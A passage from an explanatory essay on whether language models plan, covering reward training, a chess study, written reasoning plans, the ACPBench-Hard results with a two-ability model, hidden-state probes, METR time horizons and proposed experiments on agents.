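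The Qwen Pilot Team describe reward training as a targeted refinement that steers the model towards lines of reasoning it could already have produced. The experiments support this for single tokens, but small changes at many tokens can add up to a very large change in the whole answer. The base model may therefore be able to produce each token of an answer and still have practically no chance of producing the whole answer. For example, if it gave each of 38 crucial tokens a probability of 0.3, it would make that series of choices about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Other series of choices also lead to correct solutions, which is why the base model sometimes succeeds.

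A high share of unchanged tokens is also weak evidence that training changed little. Much of a written solution consists of digits, operators and the ends of phrases, which hardly any training would alter, and different choices at a few other positions may lead to a different solution. If reward training taught a model to plan, the effect could well be confined to the few positions where the model chooses between approaches. The study compared output distributions, so it does not show what the network computes at those positions.

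Reward training sometimes promotes candidates that were previously unlikely. Researchers took small language models through the whole training sequence on chess, from pretraining on human games to reward training on puzzles. Rewards strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard puzzles they raised the probability of correct moves that the models had previously considered very unlikely. The reweighting reply fits the easy puzzles much better than the hard ones.

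### Plans written out in the text

Models trained on verifiable rewards usually write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. They break a problem into intermediate steps, try an approach, find a contradiction and start again, although no one trained them to do each of these things separately. Some of this text is an explicit plan, such as a numbered list of steps that the model then carries out.

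Written planning happens over a whole text, unlike the unwritten planning that researchers used rhymes to look for. Every token of a written plan becomes input to all later forward passes, so a model can keep a plan without holding it in any single hidden state. A model can also search by writing. If it writes that one route leads to a dead end, goes back, tries two others and picks the shorter, it has generated alternatives, compared their outcomes and selected one over the course of the text, even if no single pass compared anything.

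The steps a model writes may not be what produces its answer, however. Kambhampati's group found that wrong or irrelevant steps could work as well as correct ones on a formal task. The natural test is to change a step in the written plan. If the model carries out the new step, the plan guides what it does. This is much easier than intervening on hidden states, because it only requires being able to supply the model's text.

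Benchmarks from classical planning show which parts of planning a language model does well in writing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions divided equally among eight tasks. Some tasks concern a single step, such as listing the actions currently allowed or saying what an action would change. Others concern everything that could ever happen, such as determining whether a fact can become true at all, or identifying landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point on every route to the goal.

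The researchers tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion weights. The models answered directly, or after written reasoning, or as agents that kept files of the states still to explore, the states already visited, the dead ends and the possible answers. Huang and colleagues then asked whether one underlying ability could explain which questions each model got right, using a method from educational testing. In the version that fitted best, there are two abilities, and a model's chance of answering correctly is

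σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is the model's level of one ability, each b is how much of that ability the question requires, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and a 20% chance on the other answers correctly 18% of the time.

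Answering questions about single steps depended mostly on what Huang and colleagues call "operational reasoning", which improved with model size and with written reasoning. Answering questions about landmarks and about what can ever be reached depended mostly on "structural enumeration", which barely changed. Seven of the eight models that could use the search files properly did no better overall with them than with ordinary written reasoning. Prompting the models to think about landmarks and reachability helped some and made others worse.

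The difference makes sense because the two groups of questions require different amounts of search. Whether a driver can load a parcel now depends only on where the driver and the parcel are, but concluding that the parcel can never reach an island requires ruling out every possible sequence of moves. The result also agrees with the finding by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues that models seldom recognise an impossible task.

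The two abilities are a statistical summary, though, and their names are an interpretation. Using two abilities instead of one raised the method's accuracy in predicting held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the study didn't compare models before and after reward training. The study found that longer reasoning text improved one part of planning but not another in these models.

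Models may fall short partly because they don't express information the network contains. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to judge from the hidden states whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own written judgements were right 50% of the time. As with the rhymes, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

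### What finishing a long task shows

Results on practical work look far more impressive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the horizon on its tasks, mostly software, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour, and later models have reached several hours.

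This is strong evidence about behaviour, and it rules out the idea that a system which produces one token at a time must become incoherent after a few paragraphs. But a model could complete a task of several hours through quite different processes, even though a person who did the same work would certainly have planned it. The model could write a plan and follow it, search through designs in its reasoning text, or apply a routine that reward training had reinforced on many similar projects. It could also work in small steps, running the tests after each change and fixing whatever failed.

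Working in small steps is effective in software because the computer reports most mistakes and the model can undo them, so an agent doesn't need to know in advance which designs will fail. To answer a reachability question in ACPBench-Hard, however, the model has to rule out every route without trying any of them in the real world. A model could therefore be good at long software tasks and still poor at structural enumeration. The two results also come from different models, so they don't even appear to conflict.

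Experiments could separate these processes. Researchers could delete or alter an agent's written plan halfway through a task and see whether its later work changes. They could also withhold test results or make some steps irreversible, like a bad push in Sokoban. Either change would hurt an agent that relies on trial and error much more than one that compares outcomes beforehand. If an agent kept to its original design after losing the written plan, and its remaining text didn't reveal that design, researchers would have good reason to look for the plan in its hidden states.
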